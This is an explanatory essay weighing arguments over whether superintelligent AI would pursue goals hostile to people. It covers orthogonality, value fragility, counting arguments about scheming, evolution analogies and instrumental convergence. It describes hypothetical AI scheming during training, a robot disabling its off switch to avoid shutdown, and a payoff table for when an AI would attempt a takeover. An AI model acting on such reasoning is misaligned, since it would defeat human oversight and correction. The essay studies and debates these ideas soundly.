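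Dung finds some support for this argument in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Engineers can train a system to do well on almost any reward function, as long as rewards aren't too rare. Video game programs have learned to go round in circles indefinitely, and very competently, because that collected rewards. Dung treats the reward function as the system's final goal, which is disputable. He also leaves open whether a wide range of reward functions could produce the broad real-world ability of a superintelligence.

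**The same holds for any superintelligence humans could build, directly or indirectly.** Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable here, because people might build a superintelligence through many rounds of self-improvement, and that process might not be able to reach every goal. He calls it "incompleteness" if no superintelligence that people designed could have certain large categories of goals, and "convergence" if every one of them would end up with one of a small set of goals.

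He argues that the builders would resist convergence. A builder with goal G wants a successor that also pursues G, whether the builder is a human team or an AI improving itself. For convergence to happen, nearly all of these builders would have to fail, including those who saw the danger and tried to prevent it. He also asks why failed attempts should narrow the range of goals rather than widen it, since accidents usually add variety. He thinks convergence sounds plausible when people talk about rational beings who share a morality, but ridiculous when they talk about very efficient algorithms that all perform the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

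The argument is less effective against incompleteness, as Armstrong accepts. Some goals might be out of reach even if most are not.

He also argues from Oracles, superintelligent systems that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose someone connected an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI could ask what each action would lead to and choose the one that best served G. Together, the two would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who rejects the thesis must therefore hold that nobody can build an Oracle. A critic could accept this, reasoning that if every superintelligence came to care about the same things, an Oracle would care about them too, and might lie to prevent a bad use of its answers. But the critic would have to explain why nobody could make a system that predicts very well and does nothing else.

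For machines that people could build, Armstrong defends only the weaker conclusion that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals. He doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for such machines.

### The strong form

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, from an online reference work on AI safety, separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that an agent with any achievable goal is possible. The strong form adds that the agent need not be complicated, twisted, inefficient or bad at reflecting on itself, and that wanting something for its own sake creates no difficulty beyond working out how to get it. If the strong form is right, a superintelligent paperclip maker would not need a blind spot that stopped it noticing that paperclips are pointless and held it back in other ways.

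Suppose aliens offered you a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip you made. You would have no special trouble working out how to find wire, build factories and fund research into better methods, while still looking after yourself. You would need to estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and choose the plan that would produce the most, but you wouldn't need to decide whether paperclips are worth having. A machine that wanted paperclips without being paid for them would face the same planning problem, so according to the strong form it could do at least as well as you.

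You would fail at some goals even for that price, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. A machine with this goal would also fail, but only because the goal is impossible.

If a machine redesigning itself found it harder to keep wanting paperclips than to keep wanting everyone's welfare, that would be evidence against the strong form. Arbital's reply compares the machine to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would foresee the murders and now thinks them bad. A machine that wants paperclips would likewise refuse a redesign that led to fewer of them. A commenter on the page objects that this shows only that an agent would try to keep its goals, not that it could become arbitrarily powerful while keeping them.

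Another objection is that the usual arguments prove too much. One of them is that the range of possible minds is so vast that some presumably want paperclips, but by the same reasoning some believe that 2 + 2 = 5. Arbital accepts that the size of the range proves little by itself. The other arguments distinguish the two cases, because a mind that loved paperclips could still do science as well as any other, but one that got its sums wrong would be a poor engineer.

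Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that the strong form might well be true but thought 99% confidence in it was far too high. In comments on the page, he suggested that a large mind might have to spend effort suppressing internal processes that were good at spreading themselves but did nothing for its goal. A system whose only goal was to expand could save some of that effort. Complicated goals might also take more effort to pursue than simple ones, so Christiano expected any failure of the thesis to affect human values sooner than the goal of making paperclips, which makes most plausible failures bad news. But he did not expect a small handicap to matter much. In his rough model of a two-way race for control of the world, where luck typically changes a project's productivity by a factor of two, a project that was 5% less productive still had about a 48% chance of being ahead.

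*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant machine could have the goal of making paperclips but argues that it would be unlikely to win a long competition. "Paperclip" is a human-scale concept, and a machine whose understanding of physics kept changing would have to keep translating it into new terms. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would avoid this extra work. The essay doesn't estimate how much work this would be, and it might be trivial for a mind able to run a solar system. The essay also concedes that a machine with a crude goal might win early and shut out its rivals. Even if the argument is right, machines that win because they value intelligence need not value people.

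### What the thesis does not claim

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible. It is not a claim that bad goals are likely or that alignment, the task of giving AI systems the goals people want them to have, is hard. Bostrom notes that nearly every combination could be logically possible without being easy to build. Armstrong expects particular teams using particular methods to build the first advanced AIs. These teams, he thinks, will probably aim for a narrow range of goals, so for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

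The name "orthogonality thesis" encourages a stronger reading, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* reports a poll asking readers what the thesis implies, in which 14 of 16 answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. The poll was tiny, and some respondents may have taken "no relationship" to mean only that neither logically determines the other. But the stronger reading does not follow from the thesis. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, nearly all the superintelligences people build might be kind, perhaps because developers want them to be and find a way to make them so.

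People who hope to build a friendly superintelligence depend on the thesis as much as pessimists do. If every advanced AI ended up caring only about its own survival, whatever its designers did, nobody could build one that cared about people.

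## The argument that a superintelligence would probably not care about people

Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could love people or want only paperclips. Pessimists think something like the paperclip machine is much more likely. *The Problem* (2024) sets out the official view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded and Soares now leads. It states that a superintelligence is "very likely to pursue the wrong goals". If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, a machine that neither hated people nor cared about them would still want the resources they live on.

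The economist Bryan Caplan complained in a 2016 blog post that this step from possible to likely was missing. Yudkowsky had listed four statements, from "AIs are not automatically nice" to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem, and asked which Caplan denied. Caplan agreed with the first but thought it was a flimsy reason to worry, since no species is automatically nice, including ours. He said the conclusion needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found this premise plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he feared those AIs no more than he feared existing un-nice governments.

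Yudkowsky asked in reply whether Caplan thought a paperclip maximiser would be harmless, would never become much smarter than people, or would never be built by accident. Another reader pointed out that every large computer program has had bugs, so a dangerous AI could be built without anyone wanting one.

Caplan was right about the logic, though, and the forum post that polled readers about the orthogonality thesis makes the same point. Pessimists therefore need an argument about probability. They have offered three, about how easily human values break, how few goals are humane, and how training works.

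### Losing one value could ruin the rest

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by values inherited in detail from human ones. *Complexity of value*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, separates two ideas behind this claim. Human values are complex if no short list of rules can sum them up, and fragile if losing even a small part of them could lead to a result that most people would find unacceptable. Yudkowsky's argument requires value to be more like a phone number, where one wrong digit keeps you from reaching your friend, than an exam, where nine right answers out of ten still earn 90% of the marks.

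He gave three examples. A mind with every human value except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another might want the feelings that people enjoy without caring whether they were about anything real, so it would feel that it had helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so nobody would be there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was not sure this last mind was possible. He also didn't think every missing value would be fatal. In *In Praise of Boredom* he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three whose loss would matter most.

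Yudkowsky argued that a mind could succeed without developing boredom. An agent has to try new things to find better methods, but it would explore only as long as exploring was useful. Once it had found the best way to make paperclips, it would use that way over and over. People want novelty for its own sake, which is a different and much more unusual trait.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) uses a thought experiment to show how hard it would be to write down human values. An unstoppable genie says it will return in fifty years and enforce whatever consistent moral principles you give it, throughout the universe and forever. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone tells it.

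If you tell the genie to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one blissful moment. If you specify human pleasure, it could alter people's brains so that lying still on the ground felt as good as anything can. To minimise human suffering, it could painlessly kill everyone. To satisfy people's desires, it might rewire them to want only to lie on the ground. That would be easier than building a utopia, because people's desires are often inconsistent and one person's can conflict with another's.

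These examples are good evidence that the best-known short moral theories would make terrible instructions for an all-powerful machine that followed them literally. They are weaker evidence about machines that nobody instructs this way. Developers don't create today's AI systems by writing a moral theory into them, and unlike the genie, a machine might accept correction. Muehlhauser and Helm also thought a promising way to choose a machine's goals was to start from what people would want under ideal conditions, such as having better information.

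The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, grants that a slightly wrong goal could ruin the future if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as possible over the long term, because two standards that match on ordinary outcomes can differ completely on the most extreme ones. But he notes that nobody has worked this argument out rigorously, and that it seems to apply to people as well. Any two people's values differ slightly, so by the same reasoning a future optimised for your neighbour's values might be worthless by yours. The argument also seems not to apply to some values. A machine that cared even a little about how things went by other people's standards would have a reason to leave them something they wanted.

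Carlsmith's main reply is that people only need a machine that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one they would trust to remake the universe. He thinks such a machine could have somewhat odd values and still be safe. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If the AI uses schmonesty only to rule out certain actions, it may still rule out the dangerous ones. Similarly, a program that has learned a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still recognise cats reliably in new photographs, though the error would matter more if the program had to produce the most catlike image possible.

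However, a machine that also has a long-term goal may look for ways around its own scruples. If it won't lie, it may find a way to gain power without lying. Carlsmith accepts that this is a serious problem, especially for a machine with many routes to power.

Yudkowsky himself now relies less on fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the 2025 book doesn't emphasize the point much because current methods are too crude to produce a near miss, such as an AI that values love, fun and novelty but not music. He expects an AI's goals to be much further from ours.

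### Counting possible goals

Another way to argue that an AI's goals would be far from ours is to count the alternatives. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, sets out the reasoning:

1. A superintelligence will end up with one of a vast number of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals are compatible with human survival.
3. Unless there is a good reason to think that training favours that share, the superintelligence will probably have a goal outside it.

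The conclusion depends on how probable each goal is. Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals, of which 10 are humane. If every goal is equally likely, the chance of a humane one is 10/1,000, or 1%. But if developers select for good behaviour, and this makes each humane goal 500 times as likely as each of the others, the humane goals have a total weight of 10 × 500 = 5,000 against 990 for the rest. The chance of a humane goal is then 5,000/5,990, or about 83%.

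Training could also make humane goals less likely. Suppose it favours simple goals, so that each extra binary digit needed to describe a goal halves its probability, and suppose humane goals need ten more digits than the others. Each humane goal is then 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, as likely as each of the others.

| Assumption | Weight of each humane goal | Weight of each other goal | Chance of a humane goal |
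|---|---|---|---|
| All goals are equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Training favours humane goals | 500 | 1 | about 83% |
| Training favours simple goals, and humane goals are complex | 1/1,024 | 1 | about 0.001% |

The number of goals is the same in every row. For a humane goal to be more likely than not, training would have to favour each humane goal over each inhumane one by more than 99 to 1, and we can't learn whether it does by counting goals. Even the count is partly arbitrary. Someone could list "make red paperclips" and "make blue paperclips" as separate goals, which would increase the number of inhumane goals without any new evidence about AI.

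Belrose and Pope (2024) make this objection at length in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They respond to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, meaning an AI that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. According to that argument, there are "more" possible schemers than non-schemers, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to pretend, while an AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training.

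Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can never learn arithmetic. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks on 992 addition problems, using numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems, with 19,999 possible answers. A network that had learned the 992 training answers could in principle give any of the 19,999 answers to each of the remaining problems. Almost every way of filling in those answers gets nearly all of them wrong, yet the trained networks learn to solve problems they haven't seen.

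Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who showed that bad networks exist by deliberately training some to do almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Many of these were close to the networks that ordinary training finds, but ordinary training avoids them, so it doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which treats outcomes as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often. In other cases, the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't" could give every event a 50% chance.

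Readers who defended the counting argument replied that they had never meant to treat all goals as equally likely. They weight goals by how simply a network can represent them, which also helps to explain why networks learn addition, though they think the simplest goals would be things like maximising blackness rather than helping people. They also argued that addition differs from goals because a network with the wrong rule for addition will usually get training problems wrong, and training will correct it. But a clever AI with the wrong goal could give all the right answers, because it would know that bad behaviour would get it changed.

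This reply is good if an AI already has a bad goal and understands its situation well enough to hide it. It is weaker if the AI learns to be helpful before it can deceive people that way, since it would then have no bad goal to protect. The reply also shifts the argument from counting to two questions about training, namely how simple humane goals are for a network and when an AI acquires them.

Belrose and Pope go too far in the other direction when they put the chance that scheming emerges by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a danger does not make the danger improbable. They give some positive reasons to think scheming is unlikely, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to a subtle cue. But they state these reasons very briefly,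 and a figure that low needs much more support.

### Training may produce a different goal

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mainly on how developers make AI. As Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, explains, engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can read the resulting numbers and see what the system wants. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

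1. Training strengthens whatever produces good behaviour, whatever the motive behind it.
2. Many motives can produce the same good behaviour. Training tends to find the ones that are easiest to create, and these are often proxies, things that merely go along with the intended goal during training.
3. Greater intelligence and new technology bring options that never came up in training, and some of these separate the proxy from the intended goal.
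4. A superintelligence would therefore want something strange, and a world full of flourishing people would not be the most efficient way to get it.
5. It would be powerful enough to get what it wanted, and people would die as a side effect.

The book's online supplement illustrates the second step with an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or its owner's approving looks. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour in a more intelligent AI with more options.

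The argument's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it did not make them want that. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another part of the supplement, starts with the example of squirrels. A squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed would need to understand winter, food and mating. Evolution could far more easily produce a squirrel with an urge to hide nuts.

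Human taste developed in a similar way. Our ancestors evolved to enjoy sweet and fatty foods because these were good sources of energy. An alien who knew this might have predicted that people would love bear fat with honey and salt, but would hardly have guessed ice cream. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Contraception likewise separates sex from reproduction. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that an AI that seems obedient while it is weak would one day invent its "own sucralose version of subservience", something that satisfied its drives better than obeying people did.

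They also ran an online poll, which they advise readers not to take too seriously. It asked whether people would pay a dollar for a million children around the world to each be born next year with one of their chromosomes. People have 46 chromosomes, so in genetic terms this is like having about 21,739 children. Only 51% of more than 1,500 respondents said yes. At $10,000, the share fell to 30%.

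Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to make sure that the future contained happy, free people. They compare this to people not making sure that their homes contain a prime number of stones, because nothing they want depends on it. They also doubt that the AI would leave people alone. They argue that an AI with many preferences would probably have at least one that it could never fully satisfy, so it would always have a use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith objects that the AI may not act on its desire for more, because an aversion to seizing power or a fear of failing may outweigh that desire.

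### How far the comparison with evolution holds

Evolution is a real example of a powerful selection process producing intelligent beings who don't want what it selected for. But it is only one example, and it differs from AI training in important ways. Pope points out in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it. An AI encounters human values in its training data and may form concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early on. Understanding a value doesn't mean caring about it, but training can at least reward an AI for acting on a concept it already has.

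Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer to monitor it, pause it to check its progress, and design clever tests. Selective breeding may be a closer comparison, because a breeder who wants friendly dogs can choose the friendliest in each generation. This comparison is more hopeful, but a breeder has the advantage of being much smarter than the dogs, which people would not have over a superintelligence.

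*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the book, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an extended metaphor rather than a theory that data could refute. Clara Collier makes a related complaint in her 2025 review, *More Was Possible*. The book treats the fact that AIs are grown as evidence that their values will be alien, but Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs by hand. He thought then that an AI's values would change drastically as it rapidly improved itself. Changing the argument doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but Collier is right that the new argument has to stand on its own, and that evidence about today's systems should count whether it is reassuring or alarming.

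Yudkowsky and Soares agree that current AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. But they argue that an AI that deeply wants to help and an AI with stranger drives would look the same in ordinary situations, so telling them apart requires examining unusual ones. Yudkowsky and Soares find the behaviour of current systems in unusual situations worrying. They expect a superintelligence to face such situations constantly, because it would have so many more options than its predecessors had in training.

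Carlsmith thinks one of the biggest problems with the book's argument is its step from strange motives to disaster. He finds it plausible that current methods will produce AIs with strange motives, but such motives guarantee only that an AI will behave oddly in some situations, while the book's conclusion requires it to seize power in the particular situations it meets. He also doesn't think the jump from training to the real world has to be so large. Developers could raise an AI's abilities while it has no chance to do serious harm, test it thoroughly at that level, and keep training it on the kind of work it goes on to do. Even so, he says that relying on superintelligent machines with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, and that people should try very hard to avoid it.

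The second step of the book's argument also has the weakness of a counting argument. Many motives could lead an AI to paint a barn, but that doesn't show how likely training is to produce each of them. The comparison with evolution is meant to establish that likelihood, but one example of a process going wrong cannot show that a different process will almost always go wrong. The example is still a reason to take the danger seriously, and it meets Caplan's demand for a non-trivial chance without assuming that any government wants a dangerous AI.

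### Would the argument condemn our descendants too?

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) argues that its reasoning applies to our descendants as much as to AI. He summarises the reasoning as two claims, that nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and that minds which are happy or embody anything of value are rare. Our descendants will also change, through natural selection and culture, so by this reasoning they too would want unpredictable things, embody little value and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Since hardly anyone believes this, Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the argument.

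He doubts three of its assumptions in particular: that happiness is rare among minds, that knowing how a mind was trained tells us nothing about what it will want later, and that people have to get everything right at the start. He thinks people may instead be able to keep influencing AIs for a long time by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

Some people told Hanson that AI is different because it could change faster. He answered that cultural change is already fast, and that change should be measured relative to how quickly the creatures involved live and think, not in calendar years. Others said that human desires are harder to reshape than an AI's. Hanson thought the difference was small, because culture can reshape people a great deal.

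A comment under the review gives a better reply. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, but that doesn't mean every change to a car's design will ruin it. Random changes will almost certainly break the design, but an engineer who understands engines and wants a good one can improve it. Similarly, people who value happiness and friendship can deliberately raise or create others who value them too. The danger comes from letting values change without anyone guiding the change.

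This answers Hanson only in part, because much cultural change is itself drift. Nobody designed the shift from medieval to modern values, and most people today are glad it happened. A defender of the book could say that this drift stayed within limits because every generation had much the same kind of brain, whereas an AI does not have that kind of brain. But that defence relies on how different AIs are from us, and no longer on the general claim that selection produces unpredictable goals.

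Developers partly control what AI training produces. They choose the data, reward the behaviour they want and correct some of the faults they find, but they can't yet read an AI's goals the way an engineer reads a blueprint. The more control they gain, the less the engine comparison supports the pessimists' conclusion about AI.

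## The argument that a mind without human drives for power would be safe

Some writers accept that a superintelligence would not share human motives and find this reassuring. They think fears of an AI takeover depend on one human motive, the desire for power, which a machine would have no reason to have.

### Intelligence without ambition

Pinker, the best-known of these writers, complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords*, 2016). In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both. He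 thinks people mistake a circuit in the brain of one primate for the nature of intelligence.

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win a fight but don't give it the urge to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. They also argue that AI systems had no need for a survival instinct because they did not evolve, and that people can give them whatever goals they like. They expect AI to disrupt the economy and to be useful in war, but they think the robots will stay under human command.

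The strongest version of the argument puts the burden of proof on the pessimist, who has to explain how a machine that never evolved would acquire a drive to dominate. AI companies do not want to build such a drive and have good commercial reasons to remove it if it appears.

Pinker's remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which also separates intelligence from goals. But Pinker infers that a machine would have no reason to take over unless someone gave it one, while Bostrom worries that someone would have to give it a reason to spare people.

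Pinker also rejects the fear that a machine would do terrible harm by accident, for example by flooding a town because its goal was to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but can't work out what its makers meant. He adds that intelligence is the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so any intelligent system must have that ability.

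The point about testing is good, but it assumes that tests would reveal the problem. The point about stupidity conflicts with Pinker's own separation of goals from intelligence. A machine whose only goal is a steady water level has no conflicting goals to balance, however well it understands that the townspeople don't want to drown.

He also argues that an AI that did want power would need people to build its processors and connect it to the world. But people connect AI systems to networks and machinery because it is useful, and this protection weakens as they do. He adds that modern societies are careful with technology, and that rates of death in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the early twentieth century. That improvement came largely from studying accidents, so the same care would help less against a first accident too large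 to recover from.

### Survival and resources as means

The main reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun is that a machine could seek power without any drive for it. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources unless their designers specifically prevented it. Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things are useful "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".

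Bostrom lists five such things. A machine that only wants to calculate digits of π could have a use for all of them:

- **Survival.** It can calculate more digits if it keeps running.
- **Keeping its goal.** A later version that wanted something else would stop calculating.
- **Greater intelligence.** It might find faster methods.
- **Better technology.** Faster chips produce more digits per second.
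- **Resources.** With more energy and matter it can build more computers.

Bostrom thinks that in many situations this machine would have a reason to get rid of people, because they could switch it off and their bodies contain matter it could use. It would not need to hate them or enjoy ruling them to do so.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the point about survival as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee. Success has a utility of 1, and the robot succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it can disable its off switch without losing any utility, it will, because that raises its expected utility from 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to 0.9.

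The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that this argument rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, he argues that AI systems won't develop an instinct for self-preservation unless people let them evolve through blind natural selection. That may be true, but the coffee robot protects itself without such an instinct, because it has compared two plans. Boudry's better objection is that future AI systems may not choose their actions by how well they serve some lasting goal, in which case the robot's reasoning doesn't apply to them.

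The robot's incentive to disable the switch is also limited, and it would leave the switch alone if it counted disabling it as a loss of more than 0.18. Russell's remedy is to have the machine pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. When someone reaches for the switch, the machine takes this as evidence that fetching the coffee is a mistake. The remedy works only as long as the machine thinks people know better than it does what they want.

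### Three outcomes against a dead end

The coffee robot has a known goal. Another version of the argument, meant to cover agents whose goals we don't know, is that most goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

In a thought experiment, an agent faces two doors. Behind the left door, it can choose any of three outcomes, A, B or C. Behind the right door is only D, in which it shuts down permanently. We don't know the agent's goal, so we give each outcome a random utility, drawn independently from the same range.

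The agent chooses the right door only if D is the best of the four outcomes. The four outcomes can be ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and D comes first in 6 of them. The other 18, or 75%, favour the left door. With *n* outcomes behind the left door, the share favouring it is *n*/(*n* + 1), which reaches 99% when *n* is 99. Most of these rankings lead the agent away from shutdown, although we gave survival no special value.

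Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains how it works. Turner's team defined the power an agent has in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

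The proof compares goals by swapping values between outcomes. Suppose A, B, C and D have utilities of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the agent prefers to shut down (D). If we swap D's value with A's, the utilities become 3, 2, 2 and 1, and the agent goes left. Swapping D's value with B's or C's also makes the agent go left. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that don't. Turner's team showed that, in general, states with more options give an agent at least as much power under most such swaps, and that moving towards them tends to be the best choice.

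Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks this shows very little about real machines. He imagines designers replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If there are nine such states behind the right door and still three outcomes behind the left, the agent goes right under 9/12, or 75%, of random goals. By this reasoning, designers could make an AI safe just by telling it about these harmless states. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sensible agent would see the nine states as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but it means that counting states is a poor way to predict what an agent will do.

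He also objects to the swapping. A man who would help an old woman across the road and would never rob her could, in theory, have had those two values reversed. But it isn't luck that he has the values he does, because they were not drawn at random. An AI's values aren't either, so the theorem has the same weakness as the attempt to count possible goals.

"Power" in the theorem also means only the ability to achieve one's goals. An agent that wanted to save whales would seek power in this sense but might have no reason to take any from people.

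### From an incentive to a prediction

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow also uses decision theory to test the thesis. Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two of Sia's options, each is equally likely to be the better one. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others to be the best, and Gallow finds three tendencies.

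Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose the utilities of single outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so they typically lie about 1 from the average. The expected utility of an option with one certain outcome has the same spread. If an option leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, its expected utility has a spread of only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, because a good outcome often offsets a bad one. The certain option is therefore more likely to be the best available, and also more likely to be the worst.

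Sia also leans towards options that allow more choices later, as in the two-doors example. In many simple cases, it leans towards keeping its desires as they are. Gallow finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

A preference for more choices can even conflict with survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. If the game allows ten rounds, Sia has eleven plans: stop at once, play once and then stop, and so on up to ten. Ten of the eleven begin with pulling the trigger, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, it will probably play at least once.

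Gallow's other objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. A machine whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that an AI set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might take over the world's resources to build computers, but the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 did not need them.

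These results refute the idea that rationality alone makes an agent seek resources, but they are less reassuring about the machines that companies want to build. Random desires have no pattern, so Sia might love a world with ten paperclips and hate one with eleven. A company that trains an AI to earn money or cure diseases wants it to prefer more money or more cures, and an AI with a goal like that can usually use extra resources. Gallow says understanding the danger will take empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have.

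Even a machine that wants more resources might not go to extremes to get them. Thorstad, for example, accepts a salary because money is useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue power, and that they would pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for disaster needs the third, but Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first.

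Whether the third claim follows from the first depends on the size of the AI's gains and losses. Suppose a successful takeover would get an AI everything it wants, which it values at 1. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise gains the AI nothing. Cooperating with people is worth *v* to it. The AI also dislikes taking over, so it subtracts *s* from the value of an attempt. It tries only if *p* − *s* is greater than *v*.

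| Kind of AI | *p* | *v* | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, wants much more than it has | 0.01 | 0.3 | Cooperates, even if *s* is 0 |
| Very powerful, wants much more than it has | 0.95 | 0.3 | Tries to take over unless *s* is at least 0.65 |
| Very powerful, easily satisfied | 0.95 | 0.97 | Cooperates, even if *s* is 0 |

A mild dislike of harming people would restrain a weak AI but might not restrain a very powerful one. Tarsney (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion more formally in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but doubts that it helps us predict much about an agent's behavior, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing what it wants. The claim is more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. This exception matters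 here because a superintelligence might well be such an agent.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers Gallow without relying on random goals. It treats people's ability to overrule an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, and derives the direction of the agent's incentive from assumptions about its persistence. But it concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction".

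That concession seems right. Power may still be useful to a machine that has no lust for it, so Pinker, Zador and LeCun cannot rule out a takeover by pointing out that machines lack that drive. But to show that catastrophe is probable, pessimists must also show that the machine's goals would be hard to satisfy and its scruples weak.

### Whether competition breeds selfish machines

A second reply is that AI systems do go through natural selection. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made this case in 2023 in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. The biologist Richard Lewontin had set three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their traits, and some traits lead to more survival and reproduction than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three because models differ, new ones inherit features from old ones, and developers keep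 and copy the more successful ones.

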